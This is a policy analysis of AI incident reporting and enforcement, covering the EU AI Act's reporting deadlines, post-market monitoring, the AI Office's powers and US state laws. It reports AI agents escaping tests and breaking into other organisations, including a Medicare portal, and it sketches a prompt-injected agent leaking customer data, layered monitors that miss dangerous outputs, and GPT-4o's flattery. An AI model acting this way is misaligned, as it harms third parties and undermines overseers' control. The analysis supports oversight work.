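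Aviation also shows that collecting data on near misses is not enough if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, found that commercial aeroplanes and helicopters near that airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. These data existed before the collision, but nobody had acted on them in time.

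#### Volume, cost and legal exposure

The main objection to reporting near misses is that important warnings get lost among unimportant ones, which the 15,214 events also illustrate. For AI, the numbers could be far higher. If a chatbot answers a billion messages a day and one answer in a million could have injured someone who followed it, that makes 1,000 near misses a day. It also isn't obvious what to include. A filter blocking a request for help with a poison could be seen as a near miss or as a safeguard that worked.

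Reports also cost money because someone has to investigate each event. Sidhu and colleagues note that alerts from existing monitoring already place a considerable burden on the people who sort them. A large laboratory can pay for this work more easily than a ten-person company that makes hiring software.

Legal exposure may worry companies most. A report gives regulators a reason to look for violations and gives injured people evidence for a lawsuit. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This helps only a little, because a claimant doesn't need an admission if the report describes what happened. A company that expects what it reports to be used against it will read every definition as narrowly as it can, and may avoid investigating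 closely.

These objections are convincing against a general duty to report every near miss, but weak against a short list of reportable events for frontier developers. A law could require reports when a model leaves its test environment, gains unauthorised access to someone else's computers, or disables or deceives its developer's monitoring, and when an outsider gains access to its weights. Such events are still rare enough for officials to read each report, and these developers can afford to write them. A voluntary, confidential channel like NASA's would suit everything else better.

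GovAI also recommends trying out *safe harbours*, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. In aviation, the FAA's waiver mostly protects individuals who report their own honest mistakes, and it doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. A company, by contrast, can decide as policy to accept a danger because fixing it would delay a product. If an early report always protected it from fines, it could keep taking the same risk and reporting it every month. A safe harbour for AI companies should therefore not cover reckless conduct or a repeated failure that the company has not tried to fix, and it should leave victims free to sue.

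## Monitoring systems in use and reporting on time

A company can report only the failures it notices, so the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale as well as report serious incidents. Providers must collect data for as long as a system is in use, even if nothing goes wrong. If a serious incident occurs, they have a limited number of days to tell the authorities.

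A short reporting deadline achieves little if nobody notices the failure for months. Suppose a fault injures one person a day and the provider takes 60 days to notice it. If the provider then has 15 days to report it, the authority may not hear of the fault until day 75, after 75 injuries. Shortening the deadline to 2 days would bring the report forward by 13 days. Monitoring that revealed the fault on day 10 would bring it forward by 50 days, even with the 15-day deadline.

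### Planning what to watch

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how those systems perform, to check whether they still meet the Act's requirements. The provider writes a post-market monitoring plan before the sale, because it is part of the technical documentation. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, the aim is to let providers learn from experience and correct faults in time, especially in systems that keep learning after the sale.

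The original Act required the Commission to set a binding template for the plan by February 2026. Since the July 2026 amendment, the Commission only has to issue guidance, including a template, by September 2027. Makers of products such as lifts and toys may add the AI monitoring to a plan they already have under product law, if doing so protects people equally well.

Most of the data has to come from deployers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to monitor a system according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, to tell the provider what they learn. A provider that writes vague instructions will therefore receive vague data. Police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data, so the makers of police software may know least about errors that can deprive people of their liberty.

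The emergency-call software shows why the choice of data matters. With its first two safeguards, it causes 18 serious injuries a year by ranking urgent calls too low. If an update doubled that rate, the region would expect about 3 injuries in the first month instead of 1.5, but even without a fault, chance produces 3 or more in roughly one month out of five. After three months, the expected total would be 9 instead of 4.5. Chance alone would produce a total that high only about 4% of the time, but by then the update would have injured four or five extra people.

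Dispatchers' corrections reveal the fault sooner. If dispatchers normally raise the priority of 400 calls a week, chance typically changes that number by about 20, so a week with 500 corrections almost certainly means something has changed. A good plan covers both corrections and injuries. It should also include other AI systems that use the rankings, as Article 72 requires where relevant. For example, a separate program that assigns ambulances might keep postponing calls that the first system ranked low.

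### Logs, alerts and triage

Finding out why an emergency call came last requires the system's logs, the automatic records of what it did. Deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months may be enough for emergency calls but is too short for the hospitals' diagnostic system, because a missed tumour may come to light two years later. By then, a hospital that kept its logs for only six months will have deleted the evidence, so the hospitals should keep them for years.

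Companies that run large models can't read all their logs, so they rely on several layers of software. Sidhu and colleagues describe quick filters that screen questions and answers as they occur, slower programs that re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of the combined logs for patterns that neither of the other layers can detect.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10 million answers a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A filter catches 95 of the dangerous ones but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. If a slower check of the flagged answers then keeps 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false alarms, staff have to read about 186 answers a day, nearly half of them dangerous. However, the two checks together miss 14 or 15 dangerous answers a day, compared with 5 for the filter alone.

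The staff then *triage* the alarms by discarding the remaining false ones, grading the others by severity and passing the serious ones to people who can act. AI companies have no common severity scale, so two of them could grade the same event differently.

Companies also differ in what they disclose about their monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety policies of 11 developers. Six clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described a way to trace harmful content to the model that produced it. The companies may do more than they publish. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other organisations, senior Commission officials said on 31 July 2026 that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

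### Deadlines and what starts them

The table gives the deadlines for companies that build AI. The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of products with digital elements, which include much AI software. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Law or code | Event | First report due | Clock starts when | Later reports |
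|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | Complete report; no deadline |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days | As above | As above |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Other serious incidents | 15 days | As above | As above |
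| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | Not specified | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that signed it | Disruption of critical infrastructure: 2 days; serious cybersecurity breach: 5 days; death: 10 days; other serious incidents: 15 days | See previous column | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
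| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident or the danger | None specified |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred | None specified |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A severe security incident, or a security hole that attackers are already using | Warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours | The manufacturer becomes aware | Incident: one month after the fuller notice; security hole: 14 days after a fix is available |

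For high-risk AI systems, the reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days are only outer limits. Article 73, in the European Commission's text, requires a report immediately after the provider establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. After a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects its system, even if the 10-day limit is still days away.

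It is less clear what a provider must be aware of for the outer limit to start. The better reading is that the limit starts when the provider knows of the death and knows that its system was involved. A death is a serious incident only if an AI system led to it, so a provider could argue that it isn't "aware of the serious incident" until it has confirmed the cause, which might take months. The limit would then be nearly useless, because the provider already has to report immediately once a link is reasonably likely. The final guidance should settle which reading applies.

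The words "where applicable, the deployer" are also ambiguous. They could mean that the provider's time to report starts when a hospital learns of a death, even if the hospital doesn't tell the provider. The European Commission's draft guidance mostly counts from when the provider itself becomes aware. This is fairer, since a provider can't report a death it doesn't know about. The words probably refer to a deployer that has to report in the provider's place because it can't reach the provider.

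The two-day deadline for infrastructure may rarely apply to the systems that run infrastructure, because the draft guidance extends the exemption for sectors with their own reporting rules to AI for electricity, water and traffic. But those rules mainly bind the operator of a power station, which is often not the company that sold it the AI. Article 73 exempts only providers that are themselves subject to equivalent reporting rules, so the draft seems to exempt more providers than the Article allows.

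For general-purpose models, the Act sets no reporting deadline in days. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company cannot breach a duty that has no stated period. This is slightly overstated, because a court could easily find that a delay of six months was "undue". A delay of three weeks would be harder to judge, and the Code of Practice solves that problem only for companies that signed it.

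New York's rule is harder to evade than California's. In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, which gives it a reason not to investigate closely. In New York, a developer with strong evidence of an incident can't delay the report by declining to conclude that one occurred.

### One death under the EU timetable

Suppose a region buys newly released emergency-call software in January 2028, when the high-risk duties apply. On 1 March the software ranks a call about a heart attack last, and the caller dies.

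| Date | What happens | What the AI Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The caller dies, and nobody connects the death with the software | No report yet |
| 6 March | The region compares ambulance records with the software's logs and finds the low ranking | The region must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority; the draft guidance allows 24 hours |
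| 7 March | The provider receives the region's message | The 10-day limit starts and ends on 17 March |
| 9 March | The provider's engineers find that the software misread calls with poor sound | The provider must report at once, even if the report is incomplete |
| 16 March | A week has passed since the provider's report | The authority must have taken appropriate measures |
| No fixed date | The provider finishes its investigation | The provider sends a complete report |

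A strict authority might consider the provider already late on 9 March, because the region's message on 7 March gave it good reason to suspect the software. A careful provider would send a short report that day and add the engineers' findings later.

If the provider doesn't answer the region within 24 hours, the draft guidance treats the provider as unreachable, and the region takes over the provider's reporting duties. The authority should hear from both in any case. This overlap is useful because a provider that wants to play down a death can't count on being the only source.

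The timetable has a large gap before 6 March. If the region had not compared its records until June, the first report would have come in June without anyone missing a deadline. The region might still have broken its duty to monitor the software, but only if the provider's instructions required such comparisons.

### From the first report to the correction

The authority needs different information at different stages. On the first day the provider may know only which version of the software was running and that someone has died. According to Sidhu and colleagues, providers use the Commission's template to identify the product, for example by its number in the EU database and its software version, and to report what went wrong and the likely cause. Providers give a definitive cause only in the final report. Under the OECD's reporting framework, reports cover causes in much more detail from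 the beginning, for example whether people relied on the system too much.

The Commission's approach suits urgent reports better, because a long form on the first day would produce guesses or delay. But Sidhu and colleagues find two weaknesses in the template. It doesn't define an incident's "end date", so one company might give the day it repaired the system and another the day the harm stopped. It also focuses narrowly on harm to users, but the person who died was not a user of the dispatchers' emergency software. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that records who was affected, whether or not they used the system, and lets the reporter mark each date or number as known, estimated or unknown. An identification number links the first report to later ones.

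The provider must then investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance counts software updates, changes to log files and the overwriting of training data among such alterations. Article 73 does not require the provider to wait for permission, so the provider can save a copy of the faulty version and its logs, tell the authority, and repair a dangerous fault on the same day.

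Finding the cause of an incident involving an AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own, takes more than a description of what happened. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow a method from aviation, where investigators trace a crash back from the pilot's mistake to the airline's training and management. Suppose an agent reads an email that contains hidden instructions and sends a customer's data to a stranger. The agent misunderstood whose instructions to follow, which Ezell and colleagues call a cognitive error. The malicious email is a contextual factor, and the developer's failure to filter incoming text is a system factor. Each suggests a different remedy; for example, the developer can improve the filter, and the company using the agent can limit which data it can reach.

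Investigators need the agent's activity logs, including its written reasoning, and documentation of the system and the tools it used to test these explanations. Even with full access, they may remain uncertain about the cause. For example, after an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively, OpenAI suspected a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial individually.

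Once the provider knows the cause, it has to correct the fault and, if the system broke the Act's rules, tell the other deployers. These steps matter as much as the report to the authority, because 30 other regions may be running the same version.

### Do monitoring and reporting catch harm?

Automatic monitors miss many incidents. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents studied in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), as Sidhu and colleagues note. Cloud companies have good tools for detecting outages and slow responses, but a hiring tool that disadvantages a minority causes no outage. Monitors built for technical faults would probably miss an even larger share of such harms.

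Public databases such as the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database have a different weakness, because they depend largely on news reports. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Schwab and colleagues. This 55% increase could mean that AI did more harm, that more people used it, or that journalists paid more attention to it. Mandatory reports could help distinguish between these explanations if authorities also knew how much people use each system.

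#### Crashes of automated vehicles

An order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since June 2021. It covers driverless vehicles and cars with driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person supervises. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. They must report less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000.

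A company must report a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, whether or not the automation caused it. This avoids the main uncertainty in Article 73, because nobody has to decide what caused an accident before reporting it. The AI Act could use a similar trigger for deaths, for example by requiring a report whenever someone dies within a day of emergency-call software ranking their case low. Authorities would receive some irrelevant reports, since many people with heart attacks die even when the ambulance comes quickly. But they would no longer depend on the provider's view of its own product.

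NHTSA's first count, published in June 2022, also shows how heavily reporting depends on detection. In a little over ten months, companies reported 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance and 130 of vehicles with automated driving systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. Its cars send data to the company automatically, whereas some other manufacturers learned of crashes mainly from customers' complaints. Tesla also had many more cars with driver assistance on the road than most of its rivals. The figures therefore can't show whose cars were the most dangerous, and a company that monitors poorly can look safer than one that monitors well.

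Prompt reports can also mislead. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging, which was the most important fact about the software. Regulators need access to the recordings as well as the company's description.

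#### Medical devices

Medicine has decades of experience with missing and late reports. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office found that fewer than 1% of hospitals' device problems reached the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and that the more serious problems were less likely to reach it. Manufacturers already had to report problems but often never heard about them, and hospitals did not have to report. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries too. The AI Act includes deployers from the start, which is one of its strengths.

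A duty to report does not guarantee that reports arrive on time. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71% reached the FDA within the usual 30 days, and about 9% arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Many of the others had missing or invalid dates. The study could not count events that manufacturers never reported.

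#### Countries without a duty to report

Schwab and colleagues looked for four kinds of rules on general-purpose AI in 19 countries and the EU: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions with monitoring, and incident reporting. They left out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. Incident reporting rules were missing most often. Eight countries, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, had none, and France and Germany had only the EU's.

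Many existing incident-reporting provisions would be hard to enforce. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions, of which 19 specified no consequence for failing to report. Only three had both a deadline and a consequence. Two of these are in the EU's AI Act, and the third covers only Brazil's courts, which must report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours. South Korea has a binding law on AI safety but put its incident-reporting rule in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

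The World Internet Conference similarly found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Even a complete set of national duties would leave a gap, because each company reports only on its own product. Suppose five hiring tools from different providers each reject slightly too many applicants with foreign names. Someone with a foreign name who applies to employers using all five is at a serious disadvantage, but no single provider can see it. None of the rules that Schwab and colleagues examined gives any body the task of combining such reports. Financial regulators already require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause, and AI authorities could adapt that method.

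### Two disclosures in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

At least two months passed between the breach and the notice. If the portal had been European, the Code of Practice would probably have required a first report within five days of OpenAI learning that its model was involved, provided the breach was serious. California's SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because the breach apparently injured nobody. Schwab and colleagues found only two Australian provisions on reporting AI incidents, and the one addressed to AI providers is non-binding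 guidance.

Data-breach laws don't fill this gap well. They usually require the organisation that held the data to report a breach, but it can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The developer of an agent may be the only one with logs of what the agent did. A law should therefore require developers whose agents enter a system without permission to tell both the system's owner and a regulator. Such a duty would have helped Australia only if OpenAI knew about the breach well before September, and if OpenAI found out late, the failure was in its monitoring.

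OpenAI has also published incidents voluntarily. By 16 October 2026 it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Other developers and regulators can learn from these cases, though OpenAI would have looked better in the short term if it had published nothing. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes another case in which OpenAI may have reported more than the law required.

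But most of the 19 cases were at least three months old when they became public. OpenAI also decided which cases to include, and outsiders can't tell whether 19 is nearly all of them or a small selection. The number also doesn't show how often the agents misbehave. The UK's AI Security Institute separately counted 19 cases of agents taking unauthorised action, but it found them in ten test runs, so readers could compare the number with the amount of testing. Regulators have also sought information beyond what companies volunteer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that in November 2026 the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026).

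### Objections and remedies

Good logs can contain very private information. A recording of an emergency call may reveal an illness or a violent partner, and attackers can sometimes work out who the caller is even when a code replaces the name. Deleting the details protects callers but can make it impossible to find the cause of a death.

Dividing the data between the provider and the region would remove much of this conflict. The provider could receive the ranking, the software version and a call number, while the region keeps the recording. Ezell and colleagues similarly distinguish between what a company should report and what it should store for investigators to request. Companies should also restrict access to logs and make any later changes visible, to protect both the evidence and the callers.

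People who see thousands of false alarms begin to ignore them. Companies can merge repeated alerts and show the most serious first, but rules that hide alerts can also hide an important one. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that such rules should never suppress severe alerts or new types of anomaly, and that auditors should be able to check them. Authorities face the same problem, since Article 73 gives them seven days to respond to each report. Without enough staff to read the reports, they will only be able to acknowledge them by the deadline.

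The same incident may have to be reported under several laws. For example, hackers might use a security hole in an AI hiring tool to steal applicants' data and change their scores. The tool's maker may have to warn cybersecurity authorities within 24 hours under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the employer may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. If the changed scores lead to discrimination, the maker may also have 15 days to report a serious incident under the AI Act. Engineers may spend the first days filling in forms instead of repairing the tool.

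The EU has a partial remedy. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer submits each notice once, on a platform run by ENISA, which forwards it to the cybersecurity teams of all the countries concerned. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a similar single entry point for reports under several other laws, including data protection law. One form with extra questions for each law would save companies work without keeping information from any authority. This would be better than exempting companies from some of the reports, because a cybersecurity team that learns of stolen data has no particular reason to look for discrimination.

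**Fear of liability.** The Commission's assurance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing does little to protect companies from lawsuits. India's guidelines go further by proposing a national database where companies can report AI incidents without risking a penalty. Schwab and colleagues found no other country that had deliberately chosen this approach.

A database without penalties, like NASA's system for pilots, suits near misses and minor faults. It is a poor substitute for mandatory reports of deaths, because the companies with the most to hide would have no reason to take part. A country can have both. In California, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the emergency services office must publish anonymised summaries every year. The public can also report incidents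 to the state through the same channel.

When incident reports are confidential, a yearly summary comes too late to warn other companies about a fault they may share. The authority should be able to send an urgent warning without naming the company that reported the fault. It also needs to pass what it learns to regulators who can act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing agencies could deal with some of the risks that incident reports reveal, without new powers over AI. For example, if several hospitals report that an AI system recommends the wrong dose, the medicines regulator can warn every other hospital the same day.

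## Who enforces the duties, and with what powers

An incident report is of little use unless someone can investigate the company and require it to make changes. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities share enforcement with the AI Office in Brussels. In California and New York, enforcement falls mainly to the state attorney general, who has to go to court.

### How the EU divides the work

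The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most AI systems, but the European Union amended Article 75 in July 2026 to give the AI Office sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office also supervises AI in very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

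National authorities still supervise some systems even if one company built both the system and the model. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, AI for critical infrastructure and AI for the courts.

| Example | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A large language model | AI Office |
| A hiring tool built by the model's own developer | AI Office |
| A hiring tool built on another company's model | National authority for the tool, AI Office for the model |
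| An employer that uses either tool | National authority |
| A diagnostic device built by the developer of its model | National authority for the device, AI Office for the model |

The division makes sense for frontier models, because 27 national authorities could hardly all hire people able to test one. But it can slow enforcement. A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office can send the Office a reasoned request, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

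### The powers in Articles 75a to 75d

Suppose a company with €10 billion in annual turnover sells a recruitment assistant built on its own language model. In 2028, rejected applicants complain that the assistant screens out people with foreign names. The AI Office is responsible for enforcement and can gather evidence before it opens a formal investigation.

The AI Office can first ask a company for its test results. The company may ignore a *simple request*, but any answer it gives must be correct. If the AI Office asks by *decision*, the company must reply fully, but it can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

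If the answers are unconvincing, officials can inspect the company remotely or on site. They may enter its premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if someone obstructs them. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not ask whether the investigation is necessary.

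The AI Office can also order the company to provide access to the assistant, explain how it works and keep all relevant data. Officials could then submit applications that differ only in the name, without relying on the company's own tests.

At this point the company may offer *commitments*, for example to retrain the assistant and have an outsider test it every quarter. The AI Office can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the facts change, the company breaks its commitments or the company supplied misleading information. Commitments can help applicants sooner than years of litigation would. But they spare the company a finding that it broke the law, which rejected applicants could have used in their own lawsuits. The AI Office should therefore accept only commitments whose results it can measure.

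If there is no settlement, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings, hears its defence and may then decide that the company broke the law. The Office can order corrections and impose a fine, and it must publish its decision. The company can ask the Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, but the court may also increase it.

*Periodic penalties* put pressure on a company that refuses to cooperate or carry out an order. They can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The company in the example, which has an average daily turnover of €27.4 million, would pay up to €1.37 million a day.

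Articles 75a to 75d cover AI systems, while the powers over general-purpose models are in a different chapter of the Act. That chapter lets the Commission demand information, evaluate a model itself and require measures, up to withdrawing the model from the market. The Commission has adopted separate procedural rules for these evaluations and for fines. But the chapter does not provide for on-site inspections or periodic penalties. The AI Office could therefore search an office in Dublin over a recruitment assistant, but apparently not over a frontier model that had attacked another company. This is the wrong way round, because the frontier model is harder to examine from outside.

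### What a company can be fined

Article 99, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, imposes its highest fines for banned practices. Article 101 sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models. For a large company, each EU maximum is a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Company with €10 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
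| EU: banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €700 million |
| EU: most other duties, including those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
| EU: misleading information about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% | €100 million |
| EU: breach by the provider of a general-purpose model | €15 million or 3% | €300 million |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation |
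| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same |

For small firms, the lower of the two amounts applies. A ten-person company with €2 million in turnover that sells a high-risk hiring tool without testing it can be fined at most €60,000. The July 2026 amendment extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, except in fines for banned practices.

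Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report a serious incident at 3% of turnover or €15 million. The legal basis for this fine is not entirely clear, because the list of finable duties in Article 99 doesn't mention Article 73, which contains the duty to report. The list does include the duty to have a quality management system, which must contain procedures for reporting, and member states can also set their own penalties. For companies under the AI Office, Article 75c makes every breach of the Act finable, including failure to report.

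According to the consolidated text in *Remedies and penalties*, courts rather than authorities may impose the fines in some countries, and every member state must report the fines it has imposed to the Commission each year.

### California, New York and Congress

Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, and only large frontier developers can be fined. A smaller frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents, but the law sets no fine if it fails to do so. A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own safety framework, which gives it a reason to promise less in that framework.

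A company with €10 billion in turnover takes in more than $1 million every hour, so one fine under SB 53 would hardly deter it. Bad publicity may deter it more. New York's fines are slightly higher, and the state has given a new office in its Department of Financial Services the job of overseeing developers. Such an office can build expertise between lawsuits, which may be more useful than the extra $2 million in fines.

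Federal politicians have tried repeatedly to override state AI laws. One attempt, a moratorium on such laws in a budget bill, failed in July 2025 when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force must persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

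Congress has not passed any of its 2026 proposals either, including the three-year suspension, the Senate plan and the FRONTIER Act. Uuk notes that Democrats have won both chambers, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. This makes a law that only removes state rules look less likely.

The best argument for overriding state laws is that a frontier model is the same product in every state, and a federal regulator could afford better experts than California or New York can. Companies also complain of conflicting rules, but that argument is weak for frontier safety, where California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar laws. A federal law with equivalent duties and a stronger enforcer would be an improvement, but suspending state laws for three years without replacing them would leave officials dependent on voluntary disclosures.

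### Why the powers may not be enough

#### Companies hold the evidence

Authorities usually learn about a model's failure from its developer. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell warn that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

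Fines help only if the authority is reasonably likely to discover what a company hides. Suppose reporting an incident would cost the €10 billion company €40 million, mostly by delaying a product, while hiding it could lead to the maximum fine of €300 million. If the company cares only about money, it will report the incident when it thinks the chance of discovery is above 40/300, or about 13%. If the maximum fine were $1 million, it would stay silent even if discovery were certain. Authorities can raise the chance of discovery through surprise inspections, outside testers and employees who speak up.

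#### Late and understaffed authorities

Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025, and many missed the deadline. The AI Office has to oversee some of the world's richest companies, and since July 2026 the Act has required the EU to give it adequate resources. That requirement applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the yearly budget.

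*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act. Benifei believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. The amendment lets the office recover its full costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but this will help only after a successful case, which the office needs experts to win.

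#### Borders and divided responsibility

AI Office inspectors may enter premises only in the EU, while OpenAI and Anthropic do most of their work in the United States. If the logs it needs are in San Francisco, the office can only demand them under threat of a fine. An American authority could seize them, but SB 53 gives California no special inspection power. The EU and American authorities could agree to share evidence, as competition authorities do, although companies would want guarantees that their trade secrets would be protected.

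Responsibility is also divided within Europe. Suppose the recruitment assistant discriminates partly because of its model and partly because a Portuguese employer told it to prefer graduates of certain universities. The AI Office supervises the provider, a Portuguese authority supervises the employer, and the data protection authority may also have jurisdiction. The provider and the employer can blame each other, and each authority sees only part of the evidence. The Act requires the authorities to cooperate, but applicants would be better off if one authority took the lead and collected the logs from both the provider and the employer.

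### Does the Act cover internal testing?

The AI Act's two research exemptions became important after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during tests and attacked other organisations. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

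In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) reads the exemption in Article 2(6) narrowly. Pistillo compares it with EU chemicals law, which separates scientific research from product development and limits research to controlled conditions and less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that a company builds purely for a laboratory experiment would be exempt, but a model it builds to develop commercial products would not.

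Article 2(8) is harder for regulators to get around because it also covers product development. Its scope depends on what the company has done with the model.

If the model is already on the market, the company would struggle to claim that a new test took place before release. Pistillo argues that if only the company's own staff use the model, the company has still put the resulting system into service "for own use", so the Act applies. Recital 97 supports this argument because it treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But the Act's definition refers to own use *in the Union*, so a company whose only users are in California could argue that it has put nothing into service in Europe.

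The exemption is strongest for a model that nobody uses yet, even internally. Pistillo concedes that the Act arguably doesn't cover testing at this stage.

According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites this finding and argues that companies can't assume such models are outside the Act.

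The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training until the provider retires it. But this leaves open which models the duties cover. The researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around placing things on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing. A court could accept the Commission's view for models that developers later release but reject it for models they never release.

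The exception for real-world testing may not help the Commission either, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an agent that escapes and breaks into a real company has done so because of an accident in the test. Legislators should close this gap by ending the exemption as soon as a test affects someone else's computers. Researchers could still run dangerous experiments in isolation, and would answer to the regulator only if the isolation failed.

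### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and first used them that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the attacks by their agents. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation, though formally the Commission had only asked questions.

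It asked for more in November. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could begin in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but lawyers doubt that the Act applies to such research.

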